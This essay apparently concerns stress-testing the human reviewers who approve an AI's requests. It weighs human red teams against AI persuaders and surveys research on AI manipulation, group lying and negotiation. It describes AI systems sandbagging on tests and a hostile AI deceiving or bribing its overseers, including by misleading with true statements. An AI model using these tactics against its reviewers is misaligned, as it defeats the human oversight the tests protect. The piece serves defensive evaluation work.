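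The post's second argument doesn't depend on the ceiling. Even if no AI could outdo the best human at any one style of persuasion, a single AI could combine all the styles, and a favourite novelist may persuade someone Steve Jobs couldn't. Suppose each of five persuaders can persuade 30% of reviewers, and each one's success with a reviewer is independent of the others'. A persuader with the abilities of all five would persuade about 83% (one minus 0.7 to the fifth power). A team can partly match this by choosing the member who best suits each reviewer, if it can tell who that is.

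### Reasons to expect a ceiling

Natural selection may have left less room for improvement in persuasion than in other skills, because our ancestors' survival and reproduction depended on winning allies and mates, and hardly at all on proving theorems. It is therefore plausible that AI will pass us in mathematics long before it passes us in persuasion. The argument that human persuasion is near a ceiling is weaker. Selection strongly favored speed in cheetahs, yet an ordinary car can outrun one, and selection for persuasion could only work with slow neurons and one lifetime of experience.

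A better objection is that there may be a limit to how far people can be persuaded. Even a genius can't beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, and persuasion may be closer to that game than to chess. What looks like political genius may often be the right person arriving at the right time. Salespeople owe much of their success to finding willing customers and making many attempts. People also resist when they notice someone trying to influence them.

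The ceiling on persuasion probably depends on the procedure as much as on human nature. Persuasive skill beyond the human level should add little when a reviewer may approve a request only if a signature appears in a record that the persuader can't alter. It could add much more when the reviewer can weigh any consideration, over any number of messages. The objection that human teams understate the threat is therefore strong for some safeguards and weak for others, and a company can reduce the risk by giving its own reviewers stricter rules for approval.

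The last doubt is about training. A Go program can play itself millions of times and learn at once who won. Today's AIs learn about people largely from text people wrote and from human ratings, which is different from trying to change someone's mind and seeing whether it worked. Practising on real people is slow and expensive, and the result that matters may not appear for months. Practising on other AIs is cheap, but it may teach tricks that work only on AIs, as when the critics learned to win over a weak AI judge by writing at great length.

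This could delay superhuman persuasion considerably, but there are ways around it. Companies with popular chatbots have enormous numbers of conversations to draw on, including some in which users say they have changed their minds. A marketing firm could train a system directly on sales. The Astral Codex Ten post suggests that charismatic people learn social skills from fewer encounters than most people, and that a superintelligent AI could do the same. Binder's honest deal-maker needs to understand what people want but doesn't need much charm. AIs also already beat skilled humans in text chat, apparently without much of this practice, which counts against the objection.

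### Would a slight edge be enough?

Those who worry about AI persuasion often argue that an AI needn't be much more persuasive than humans to be dangerous. The best human persuaders have won over whole countries, and a slightly better AI could work on everyone at once. Suppose an excellent human gets a bad request past the reviewer 1% of the time and an AI manages 2%. If the attempts are independent, a human team that makes 20 attempts has an 18% chance of at least one success, while an AI that makes 500 over a year is practically certain to succeed at least once.

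But an AI that was no better than the human would also be over 99% likely to succeed in 500 attempts, so most of the danger in this example comes from the number of attempts and very little from the extra skill. This makes the reply hard to use as an argument that human tests are nearly worthless. If the first dangerous persuader is only a little better than the best humans, then each message from an excellent team is nearly as persuasive as one from the AI, and the main fault of the company's test was that it stopped after a day. The case against human teams is strongest for an AI far more persuasive than any human, but the existence of such an AI is also the hardest to argue for.

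### The team's score as a lower bound

On this view, a company should treat the human success rate as a lower bound on the AI's. Imagine again that the team won approval for 8 of 20 bad requests, and its best member, working alone, won 11 of 20. The lower bound should be the better result, 55%, because an AI at least as able as the team is presumably at least as able as that one person. Testing the best member again would be wise, since the highest of five scores tends to reflect luck as well as skill. Even without that problem, 11 successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate as low as about 32%. The bound also assumes that the AI has the same access to the reviewer as the humans had.

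A high score is therefore useful, but a score of zero leaves the lower bound at zero, where it was before the test.

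## The case for testing with AI persuaders instead

A company that hires five people to play an AI may be testing its reviewer against a weaker persuader than it could use. Human stand-ins were the obvious choice while AI was worse than people at arguing and lying, but the AI persuaders that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2025 and 2026 outperformed champion debaters and professional fundraisers in text chat. If the reviewer handles written requests, the hardest test now available probably uses an AI.

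An AI is also much easier to schedule. Hackenburg and colleagues could run their experiments only in four-hour windows, when human persuaders and members of the public were online together, and they paid the fundraisers £140 an hour. In the first two experiments, the debaters held 2,111 conversations and the AIs 6,489, not counting conversations where the researchers slowed the AI down. If the company tightens its approval rules after a bad result, it can test the AI against the new rules the same day.

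Testers can measure how well an AI persuades real people, how well it persuades another AI playing a person, or only whether it tries to persuade.

### Real people as targets

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies that Google DeepMind ran with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant first gave an opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, about a public policy, how to split an investment between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements to take, depending on the study.

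About a third of the participants then read a set of cards that favoured one side. The rest chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, without knowing that the researchers had instructed it to push them towards one option. The researchers also told the AI to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, in half of these chats, and not to deceive anyone or make things up in the other half. Afterwards the participants gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The researchers then explained what they had really been doing.

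This design measures changes in real people, which neither of the others can do. In the investment studies, both versions of the AI changed more minds than the cards did and got more people to stake their own bonus. Both also did better than the cards on most measures in the policy studies. But in the supplement studies, the AI without the manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made it stilted on health topics, and participants found it more repetitive there. Participants in India also responded differently from those in Britain and America in 22 of 24 comparisons.

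A company should therefore be careful about relying on someone else's result. If a finding about investment funds doesn't hold for food supplements, it may not hold for a reviewer who approves software changes either. The company would do better to run the test on its own reviewers, with bad requests mixed in with good ones.

The company also needs to choose the right comparison. Akbulut and colleagues compared the AI with cards, so they can show that conversation adds something to one-sided reading, but not that the AI is more persuasive than a skilled person. Hackenburg and colleagues could show that because they compared the AI with human persuaders. The most useful comparison for the company is probably the same bad requests with nobody arguing for them. If reviewers wrongly approve 4% of those requests, and 15% when an AI argues for them, persuasion accounts for 11 percentage points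 and ordinary carelessness for the other 4.

### Another AI as the target

Tests on people are slow, and some requests are too dangerous or upsetting to try on them. A tester can instead write a description of the reviewer's job, rules and temperament, have one AI play the reviewer, and have another try to persuade him. This test can run thousands of times overnight.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, describe two OpenAI tests in which one model tries to influence another. In MakeMePay it tries to get the other model to donate money, and in MakeMeSay it tries to get it to say a particular word. No person takes part in either test, so the results can show that one model is better than another at influencing an AI, but not whether people would give in to the same things. Kowal and colleagues point out that many researchers doubt that today's models are good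 substitutes for human subjects.

The choice of target can change how the persuader behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative techniques more often with AI-simulated participants than with real people. When Kowal and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the persuader but changed which AI played the user, GPT-4o's refusal rate on the most harmful topics fell from 28% to 19%.

Simulated targets are still useful for finding persuasive approaches. If an approach works on the simulated reviewer, the company can try it on a few real ones to see whether it works on them too. If nothing works on the simulated reviewer, the company has learned much less, because the search would miss any approach that works only on humans.

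### Whether a model will try at all

Kowal and colleagues, a team led from the research organisation FAR.AI, built the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), which measures whether a model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds. It covers 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial views, conspiracy theories, statements that would undermine human control of AI, and clearly harmful acts such as kidnapping.

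For each statement, the tested model is told to convince a user that the statement is true or that they should act on it. The user is another AI, which starts out disbelieving the statement (between 0 and 20 on a 100-point scale) and argues back. They talk for three rounds. A third AI judges whether each of the tested model's messages was an attempt to persuade, and a separate check identifies refusals.

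Every model tried to persuade on every harmless topic. On the clearly harmful ones, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried in about 30% of cases, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini nearly always refused. GPT-4o tried in 59 of 100 cases, but it refused every time the researchers asked it directly for help with the same acts. Its safety training seems to have covered requests for help with a crime much better than requests to persuade someone else to commit one.

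Kowal and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards they had weakened. Across five kinds of serious harm, the ordinary version attempted persuasion on 48% to 91% of topics, and the modified version on 93% to 100%.

The scoring is reasonably sound. The AI evaluator agreed with the majority of three human readers on 84% of a sample that deliberately included hard cases. When four other evaluators scored the same conversations, GPT-4o's attempt rate on the harmful topics stayed between 56% and 65%. But the evaluator did hardly better than guessing when grading how strongly a message tried to persuade on a hundred-level scale, so APE records only whether there was an attempt.

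*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), a summary for general readers, explains why the researchers count attempts at persuasion. A message that fails on everyone in an experiment might still work on someone more vulnerable, and when the subject is terrorism, even a very low success rate is serious. Counting attempts also avoids exposing real people to the message.

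APE cannot measure how dangerous an attempt is, because it counts a clumsy message the same as a brilliant one. Testers also cannot assume that more manipulation means more influence. In the DeepMind policy studies, 30.3% of Gemini's messages contained a manipulative technique when its instructions called for manipulation, compared with 8.8% when they did not, but the two versions were about equally likely to change people's minds. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less success.

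APE also tests models that are following instructions, whereas the AI that worries the company might mislead its reviewer without being told to, perhaps after months of honest work. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their category on human control, and regard obedience to an open request as only a first check. But obedience still matters when choosing a stand-in, because a model that refuses to argue for a bad request can't play the adversary, however persuasive it is.

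These scores go out of date quickly. After Kowal and colleagues told Google about their results, a newer version of Gemini 2.5 became more than 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme topics. FAR.AI's later follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, reports that GPT and Claude models had improved but Gemini had got worse.

### What developers measure, and what the rules ask for

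Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an explicit threshold for manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, to the point of adding to the expected harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. Before releasing such a model to the public, Google is supposed to put safeguards in place and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects to revise it.

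Google DeepMind (2026) says studies like Akbulut's are the foundation for how it tests its models against this threshold. For Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), 610 people either chatted with an AI or read cards. Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the cards on most measures, but it fell far short of the level that would trigger an alert and was not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

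That last finding is weaker than it sounds, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety researchers should worry more about missing a danger than raising a false alarm. They want anyone who reports "no significant difference" to show that the true difference is too small to matter, which takes a separate statistical test.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was also among the models that, taken together, out-persuaded the experts in the Hackenburg study. The two results are compatible, since Google asks whether a model could cause severe harm and Hackenburg and colleagues asked whether AI persuades better than people do. But a company can't assume that a model below the threshold is no more persuasive than a human.

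Google's threshold also doesn't cover the reviewer's situation very well. The framework treats manipulation as a form of misuse, in which a person uses the AI to influence other people. It puts an AI that undermines its own overseers under a separate heading, which covers stealth and awareness of its surroundings. In one of the stealth tests in the Gemini 3 Pro report, the model worked in customer support and could do better by breaking rules without getting caught. This tests evasion, but the company wants to know whether its AI could persuade the reviewer.

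The UK AI Security Institute funded and co-wrote the Hackenburg study, which used the most demanding human comparison of any test described here. Kowal and colleagues describe a cheaper method, in which people judge how persuasive a piece of writing is. OpenAI's ChangeMyView test and a 2024 Anthropic study both used this method. The persuader can't adapt to the reader in such a test, so the test leaves out much of what a persuader would do with our reviewer.

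According to Akbulut and colleagues, both the EU's AI Act and its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI define harmful manipulation mainly by the harm it causes. The Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where they cause significant harm or are likely to. Harmful manipulation in this sense is hard to test for directly, because no ethical experiment can cause significant harm on purpose. Akbulut and colleagues measured milder effects instead, and argue that developers should also count manipulative attempts because they can observe those before release.

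### Will the AI play its part?

The most obvious objection to an AI stand-in is that it may not try to persuade. If the company's AI declines to argue for a bad request, the reviewer will get a perfect score without having resisted anything. A developer can avoid open refusals by using a version of the model without the usual safety training, but most companies that buy their AI can't.

Underperformance is harder to spot. Sometimes the cause is just poor instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues told their AIs to rely on facts and evidence, which earlier research had found to work best, and a tester who typed "be persuasive" might have got a weaker persuader. But a model might also recognise the test and do badly on purpose. Vaccaro and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of current safety tests, and developers have begun to look for it. The assessment of chemical and biological risks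 in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, has a section on deliberate underperformance.

The company is running the test because it fears that an AI might work against it, and an AI doing so would have good reason to let the reviewer win. The five human persuaders have no such reason, particularly if the company pays them a bonus for each success, so they can serve as a check on the AI. If the AI gets 1 of 20 bad requests approved and the humans get 8, the company should suspect that the AI was badly instructed or holding back.

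Research ethics limit what any stand-in can do, whether human or AI. Akbulut and colleagues invented the funds, supplements and charities in their studies so that nobody would really be harmed. Reviewers could agree in advance to an unannounced test, but a decent company still wouldn't let anyone threaten them or exploit a divorce, as a hostile AI might. Tests with AI persuaders also create their own risk, because transcripts marked with what worked could help someone train a better manipulator. Partly for this reason, the Security Institute's policy kept Hackenburg and colleagues from publishing most of their transcripts.

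Finally, today's AI can stand in only for current persuaders, so its success rate, like the human team's, is a lower bound on what a superhuman persuader could achieve, though often a higher one than the human team's. But the company can repeat the test with each new model to see whether the rate is rising. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that large human-subject studies can take months while models change from week to week, and they suggest using benchmark scores to predict which new models need a full study.

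### People working with AI

The company can let the five people and the AI work together. The AI could draft replies in seconds and recall every earlier message, while the retired investigator decided which draft would suit this reviewer. The humans could also write the lies the AI refused to write and notice when it wasn't really trying.

If the company is worried about human fraudsters, a team of people using AI closely resembles the real threat, because fraudsters can use AI too. The team is a less direct stand-in for an AI acting alone. It could still roughly preview a later model, because the people supply judgement that current models may lack and a later model may have. This works only if the people improve on what the AI would have done alone. They might instead choose worse drafts, or spend so long choosing that they lose the AI's advantage in speed.

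In work on how much AI helps people do harm, Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to find out. The tester runs the same task with people alone, the AI alone, and people using the AI. The uplift, or how much the AI helped the people, is the mixed team's score divided by the people's score. The synergy is the mixed team's score divided by the better of the other two scores. Suppose the five win approval for 8 of 20 bad requests, the AI for 10, and the mixed team for 12. The uplift is 12/8 = 1.5 and the synergy is 12/10 = 1.2, so the mixed team is the hardest of the three tests for the company.

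With only 20 requests, however, the difference between 10 and 12 could easily be luck. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect that matters. To have that chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 50% and 60%, the company would need about 640 requests for each group. Five people with day jobs probably couldn't get through that many, but an AI could.

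The Hackenburg study disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could send AI-written text. This kept the comparison between people and AI clean but ruled out mixed teams. The study did let 43 debaters practise with the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI still did better when they had to persuade people without its help. This shows that a few hours of studying an AI doesn't make an expert as persuasive as the AI, but an expert who can use it during the conversation might do much better.

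Until someone has measured that for reviewers, the company could try all three on a small scale and put most of its effort into whichever gets the most bad requests approved. It should first give the mixed team time to learn the tool, because a team new to it may do worse than the AI would alone.

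## Do groups deceive more, or better, than individuals?

A team that plays a deceptive AI has to be both willing to deceive and good at it. Suppose one of the five persuaders, working alone, tries to deceive the reviewer about 10 of 20 bad requests and gets 4 approved. The whole team tries with 18 of 20 and gets 6 approved. The team is more willing to deceive and gets more bad requests approved, but a third of its attempts work, compared with 40% of the lone persuader's.

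Most experiments on lying in groups measure only willingness to lie. They are still useful to a tester, because reluctant liars make a weak adversary, but a finding that groups lie more is easy to misread as evidence that they lie better.

### A game with two messages

Economists often study deception with the sender-receiver game, which Uri Gneezy used in an influential 2005 experiment. Two players will earn money from either option A or option B, and only the sender knows how much each option pays. The sender tells the receiver either that A will earn the receiver more or that B will. The receiver then picks an option, and never learns what the other one would have paid.

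In *Deception through telling the truth?!* (2007), Sutter ran three versions of the game in Germany. In each, option A was better for the receiver and option B was better for the sender.

| Version | Option A: sender / receiver | Option B: sender / receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Small gain, small loss | €5 / €6 | €6 / €5 |
| Small gain, large loss | €5 / €15 | €6 / €5 |
| Large gain, large loss | €5 / €15 | €15 / €5 |

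A selfish sender wants the receiver to choose B, and the obvious way is to say that B pays the receiver more. But this works only if the receiver believes it. Gneezy, Rockenbach and Serra Garcia point out in *Measuring lying* that some senders may tell the truth because they expect the receiver to do the opposite of what they advise.

Cohen, Gunia and colleagues (2009), in *Do groups lie more than individuals?*, found that groups lied more than individuals when a lie was guaranteed to bring in the most money, but relatively less when honesty could serve as a tactic. They concluded that groups are more strategic and take whichever course pays best. The groups also reported fewer concerns about using deception, according to a review of research on lying by groups.

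*Groups Disguise Lying Better* (Okano and Goto, 2019) describes the guarantee as senders knowing that the receiver was certain to follow their message. This matters for a tester because skill at lying could not have changed what the receiver did, so the extra lying in that condition reflects only willingness to lie.

### Deceiving with the truth

Sutter's receivers were free to disbelieve the sender. He had 285 pairs of individuals play the game, then 68 pairs of teams of two or three. He asked every sender which option they expected the receiver to choose, so he could count those who told the truth expecting the receiver to reject it and pick B.

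| What the sender did | Small gain, small loss | Small gain, large loss | Large gain, large loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lied, expecting belief: individuals | 41% | 33% | 56% |
| Lied, expecting belief: teams | 23% | 23% | 21% |
| Told the truth, expecting disbelief: individuals | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| Told the truth, expecting disbelief: teams | 45% | 50% | 67% |
| Expected B either way: individuals | 67% | 61% | 89% |
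| Expected B either way: teams | 68% | 73% | 88% |

Teams sent false messages much less often than individuals did, but the difference in deception disappears when true messages sent in the hope that the receiver would disbelieve them are also counted.

That depends on why the senders told the truth. Some might have done so on principle, even though they expected the receiver to ignore it. Sutter had filmed the teams' discussions, so he could check. Of the 37 teams that told the truth and expected the receiver to choose B, 34 said explicitly that they would earn more because the receiver would not believe them. The other three wanted to avoid lying.

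Deceiving the reviewer, as the term is used here, includes misleading him with true statements. If he has come to distrust whatever the persuader recommends, a persuader who notices this could truthfully warn him against a request, hoping that he will approve it out of suspicion. A company that searched the transcript for false claims would miss this deception.

The teams' cleverness may also have cost them money. They expected receivers to follow their message 44% of the time, but the receiving teams followed it 59% of the time. Individual senders predicted much more accurately, expecting 70% and getting 72%. Receivers had no way to tell true messages from false ones. If they followed both equally often, about 55% of the individuals' attempts to deceive would have worked, compared with about 46% of the teams', and the teams would have done better by simply lying.

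That calculation is rough, and the teams faced a harder audience because the receivers were also teams and were less trusting. But it shows how a group can reason its way to a more elaborate deception that is no more effective. Some of Sutter's teams noticed that a receiver who foresaw their trick would believe the message, so they could then lie, and so on without end. Every team that discussed this ended up telling the truth.

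### Lying about a die

In the other standard experiment, the die-report task, people see the result of a die roll and report it for money. In the original version, by Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi, people rolled the die in private. Kocher, Schudy and Spantig (2016), in *I Lie?*, showed people a video of a roll instead, so they knew exactly who had lied. Reporting a one earned €2, a two €4, and so on up to €10 for a five, while a six earned nothing. They instructed people to enter the number they had seen, but the payment depended only on the number entered.

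The 273 participants each did the task three times, working alone the first and third times. The second time, some worked alone again while others joined groups of three, who watched the same video and could then chat anonymously by text for up to five minutes. Each member still entered a number privately. In half the groups, all three had to enter the same number or nobody would be paid. In the other half, each person's pay depended only on their own entry.

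In the first round, between 31% and 41% of reports were lies, depending on the condition. In the second, 61.5% of people working alone lied, compared with 89.7% of people in groups with shared pay and 86.3% of people in groups with separate pay. So talking was enough to make people in groups lie more, even without the excuse that their lie would help their colleagues.

Kocher and colleagues had research assistants read the chats. Members argued for lying in 40 of the 78 groups and for honesty in only 19. The arguments for lying were usually about money. Some members also claimed to be unsure of the task, saying for instance that they thought they could enter any number they liked. This was probably an excuse in many cases, since people who made such claims had done no worse on the questions that checked their understanding.

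The groups did not simply follow their least honest member. In 12 of the shared-pay groups, all three members had reported honestly on their own, yet 92% of the members of these groups lied after the chat. Some of them had seen a five the first time and so had no reason to lie then. The chat also led people to expect that far more participants in an earlier experiment had claimed the top payment.

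The people who always worked alone also lied more each round. By the third round 71.8% of them lied, compared with 82.1% and 84.6% of those who had been in groups, differences small enough to be due to chance. A few minutes of discussion may only have sped up an increase in lying that repetition produces anyway. A company whose persuaders are reluctant to lie could perhaps make them about as willing by letting each practise alone as by putting them in a team.

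The task also involves no deception in the usual sense. The experimenters knew what number each person had seen, and the participants were aware of this. Nobody was misled, so one lie could not be more convincing than another.

### Who pays for the lie

In most die experiments, a lie takes money only from the experimenter, whom few participants are likely to feel sorry for. In *Are groups really more dishonest than individuals?*, Castillo, Choo and Grimm (2020) repeated the Kocher experiment and then ran a second version in which each extra euro a participant claimed meant one euro less for a small local charity whose members perform as clowns for children in hospital. In a third version, the charity also received the anonymous reports and chat logs.

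| Experiment | Individuals who lied | Groups of three that lied |
|---|---|---|
| Kocher and colleagues, shared pay | 61.5% | 89.7% |
| Castillo and colleagues, experimenter pays | 40% | 67% |
| Castillo and colleagues, charity pays | 37% | 43% |
| Castillo and colleagues, charity pays and sees the reports | 27% | 28% |

Individuals lied about as much when the charity stood to lose, with no clear difference, but most of the extra lying in groups disappeared. Castillo and colleagues also found fewer arguments for dishonesty in these groups' chats. They suggest that a member who would lie alone may be embarrassed to propose cheating the charity in front of two strangers. With only about 30 groups in each condition, the study could have missed a modest difference between groups and individuals. However, the 39-point fall in group lying from the first version to the last is hard to attribute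 to chance.

Discussion can therefore make a team more reluctant to deceive, as well as less. If the five believe that the reviewer will lose his bonus every time they fool him, they may talk each other into going easy on him. The company should make sure that he doesn't lose his bonus for being fooled, and tell the team so.

In Scientific American's *The Dark Side of Collaboration*, Margarita Leib, who researches ethical decisions, describes how she and her colleagues pooled 34 research projects with more than 10,000 participants. On average, groups took 35.6% of the extra money that lying could have earned them. They lied less when they knew that lying would hurt other participants or a charity. Even in groups, then, people passed up most of the money they could have gained by lying, which an AI trained only to win would presumably not do.

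### Larger groups

The company has a team of five, and most of these experiments used groups of two or three. In *Honesty of Groups*, Muehlheusser, Promann and colleagues (2024) tested every group size from two to five with every possible mix of men and women, for a total of 18 versions of the experiment. They recruited 1,677 people online. The members of each group saw the same die roll, discussed it by video, and earned money only if they agreed on a report.

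Muehlheusser and colleagues found that groups of five lied more than twice as often as pairs. All-male groups lied more than all-female groups at every size, and groups with one woman lied much less than groups with none. Adding more women had no consistent effect. The members' own honesty, measured in a separate task, only partly explained these differences.

Larger groups did not tell subtler lies, though. At every size, the groups that lied nearly always claimed the highest payment. They also took longer to decide, which would handicap a team that has to answer the reviewer promptly.

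Groups also don't always lie more than individuals. Okano and Goto mention an earlier experiment in which pairs and individuals lied about equally often, and another with schoolchildren in which groups of three lied more than individuals at ages 11 to 13 but not at 14 to 16. Overall, groups often seem to lie more when the lie pays, is easy to justify and has no obvious victim.

### Are the lies any better?

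Okano and Goto's experiment comes closest to measuring how well groups lie. They had 52 people roll a die alone and 51 pairs of friends roll one together, in a room where nobody could watch or overhear them. They could not tell which participants lied, but they knew that honest people would report each number about a sixth of the time.

Among people working alone, 37% claimed a five, the best-paid number, compared with only 22% of pairs. Pairs most often reported a three (29% of the time), which pays reasonably well and looks innocent, so they seem to have given up some of the gain to avoid suspicion. The pairs' reports, considered one at a time, were more believable than those of people working alone.

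Taken together, the pairs' reports were implausible, because only 3 of the 51 pairs reported either of the two worst-paid numbers, when honest reporting would have produced about 17. A reviewer who judges each request separately might miss this kind of deception, but one who keeps a record could see that the persuader reports good luck too often. Nobody in the experiment had to decide whether to believe a report, so it shows that pairs tried harder to look honest, but not whether they would have fooled anyone.

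Research on police interviews is closer to the reviewer's situation, because the liars have to tell a story and answer questions about it. *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*, the review mentioned earlier, covers 20 studies, mostly of pairs. Groups of liars tend to prepare a simple story together and stick to it. Truthful groups don't prepare, and their memories gain and lose details with each retelling. As a result, the liars' accounts are often as consistent as the truthful ones, and sometimes more so. Adults who judged groups by their consistency were right between 52.5% and 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

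Preparation helps less when the interviewer asks something unexpected. In one study, interviewers questioned the members of each pair separately. Lying pairs agreed as much as truthful pairs on questions they could have foreseen, but less on surprising ones, such as where things had been in a room. This difference correctly identified between 60% and 80% of liars and truth-tellers.

Interviewers can also question the whole group at once. *Collective interviewing of suspects* describes the first such experiment, in which 21 truthful pairs and 22 lying pairs talked about a lunch they said they had eaten together. *Collective interviewing* compared real couples who lived together with friends pretending to be couples. The real couples more often questioned each other, prompted each other and finished each other's sentences. People who share a memory seem to search it together, which pairs telling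 a rehearsed story can't do.

Unexpected questions may be less useful for catching liars who are interviewed together. Leal, Vrij and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing the high-context communication style interview protocol to detect deception in pairs*, interviewed pairs of friends and pairs of strangers pretending to be friends. One of the unexpected requests was to describe a shared event in a few words and then elaborate. Readers of the transcripts were better at spotting the impostors after unexpected questions than after expected ones, but only when the interviewer had questioned the two people separately. Perhaps the second impostor in a joint interview could build on what the first had said.

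These experiments compare lying groups with truthful groups, not with lone liars, so they don't show whether groups lie better than individuals. The same review argues that groups should do worse, at least when they have to improvise, because each member must keep track of what the others have said or might be saying as well as their own story. The argument is plausible, but planning together could help as much as coordinating hurts, and the review notes that nobody had tested the effect of planning on groups. *Detecting ulterior motives from verbal cues in group deliberations* also warns against applying results from pairs to larger groups, where people tend to contribute less.

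How much the need to coordinate hinders the company's team depends on how the reviewer communicates with it. If the five write under one name through one text box, he can't question them separately or watch who finishes whose sentences. They can agree on an answer before sending it, so coordinating mainly slows them down. If he can telephone each of them without warning, they face the situation that exposes lying pairs. Catching them that way would be weak evidence that he could catch an AI, since a single program has no partners to contradict, though it can still contradict itself.

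### Groups on the receiving end

The company could also have several reviewers discuss each request. Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley tested something like this at the University of Chicago, using videos of people telling the truth or lying. Scientific American reports that groups were no better than individuals at recognising truths, but up to 8.5% more accurate on lies. Groups of three did as well as groups of six. In one of the experiments, according to Business Standard (2015), groups were right 53.2% of the time and individuals 48.7%. The groups had an advantage, but still did little better than chance.

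*Individual and small group accuracy* (2004) reports the same pattern for six students who judged privately and then deliberated. Their accuracy improved on lies but not on truths. The students in groups also became more confident in their abilities.

Other researchers have found a smaller advantage for groups. In *Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals*, Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues showed people written accounts of real and invented holidays, then the opinions and reasons of one to 13 others. Accuracy across the whole experiment, including a comparison group that saw only a summary of each story, rose from 64.6% to 66.6%. Larger groups did no better than smaller ones. The improvement may have come partly from a second look, because people who saw another person's opinion did not clearly improve more than people who saw the summary. Hamlin and colleagues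 also cite two earlier studies in which groups had no advantage. But *Thinking together* reports that a short group discussion helped people recognise fake news more than extra time to think alone did.

Discussion among reviewers is therefore probably worth trying, but it is unlikely to stop a good liar. The judges in all these experiments could only watch or read, while the company's reviewer can demand evidence. A second reviewer may help more by thinking of a document to ask for than by judging the persuader's tone.

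If groups are a little better than individuals at noticing lies, a team of persuaders might also be a little better at catching its own unconvincing ones. Before the team sends a lie, four members can read it as the reviewer would and point out what sounds wrong. None of these studies tested this, but it would improve the lies more directly than encouraging everyone to feel comfortable about lying.

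### From a die roll to a reviewer

The laboratory games leave out most of what a persuader does. A sender in Sutter's game chose between two fixed sentences, which anyone could deliver equally well. The sender did not have to forge evidence or explain it away, answer follow-up questions, or stay consistent with a story told a week earlier. The receiver did not know what either player stood to earn, and so had no particular reason to expect deception. The company's reviewer does have a reason to expect it, and he can check claims and come back to them.

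A red team also differs from Kocher's participants in having permission to lie. The participants lied despite being told to report what they had seen, and in the chat they could find reasons to ignore that instruction. Being asked to lie by the company should remove much of a red team's reluctance before its members discuss anything, as it did for the student debaters who competed to argue well for wrong answers. The jump from 61.5% to almost 90% is therefore probably much larger than the gain the company would get from having five red teamers work as a team instead of alone. Some reluctance could return over a long test, once the persuaders like the reviewer, and the charity experiment suggests that discussion might then make them less willing to lie.

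The interview studies are a better guide to sustained deception, since the liars prepared stories and answered questions about them. But they were defending an account of the past for the length of an interview, rather than trying to get someone to make a decision over weeks of ordinary work.

The company can fill some of the gap in its own test. For each bad request, it can record whether the persuaders tried to deceive the reviewer, whether he believed the false thing they wanted him to believe, and whether he approved. It needs all three because he might approve without believing it, or believe it and refuse for another reason. It should also ask the persuaders what they intended, or it will miss true statements that were meant to mislead. Each persuader should work alone on some requests and with the team on others, with harmless requests mixed in.

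In the example at the start, the team got 6 bad requests approved and the lone persuader got 4, entirely because the team tried more often. If the real test has the same result, the company doesn't need a team, because it could get a higher score by asking its best liar to lie every time.

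## Do teams out-negotiate individuals?

Negotiation experiments resemble the company's test more than the lying games do, because both sides talk freely, each wants the other to agree to something, and either can refuse. Researchers can also score the result in money or points, and many have compared teams with individuals.

### Splitting a total and enlarging it

Suppose a supplier is selling a machine to a factory for delivery in March. The machine is worth $40,000 to the supplier and $50,000 to the factory. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, and their gains always add up to $10,000. This is distributive bargaining, in which the parties can only split a fixed amount.

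Now suppose delivery in January would be worth an extra $6,000 to the factory and cost the supplier $2,000 in overtime. If they discover this, they can agree on January and share $14,000. Looking for trades that enlarge the total is called integrative bargaining.

| Deal | Supplier gains | Factory gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45,000, March | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| $48,000, March | $8,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
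| $49,000, January | $7,000 | $7,000 | $14,000 |
| $52,000, January | $10,000 | $4,000 | $14,000 |

Most real negotiations involve both finding trades, such as the January one, and bargaining over price. A supplier may be good at one and bad at the other.

A persuader who wants a bad request approved is mostly doing distributive bargaining, because any access or freedom it gains makes the company less safe. But the reviewer's interests are not quite the same as the company's. An AI could find a colleague to take over a task the reviewer hates in return for approval. Finding a trade like this, which benefits the AI and the reviewer but harms the company, takes integrative skill.

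A truly bad request also differs from the machine sale because the reviewer shouldn't accept any version of it. The sale would be similar if the factory could afford only $38,000 for the machine and had no use for early delivery. Every price would then leave one side worse off than no deal, so the two sides shouldn't make one. A persuader with a bad request succeeds by getting the reviewer to agree anyway.

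### A larger total, but not a larger share

In two experiments that remain the standard reference on teams in negotiation, Thompson and colleagues (1996) found that joint profit rose when at least one side was a team. Teams found more trades between issues than lone negotiators did, and more often discovered points on which both sides wanted the same thing without knowing it. The two sides also exchanged more information and judged each other's interests more accurately when a team was present.

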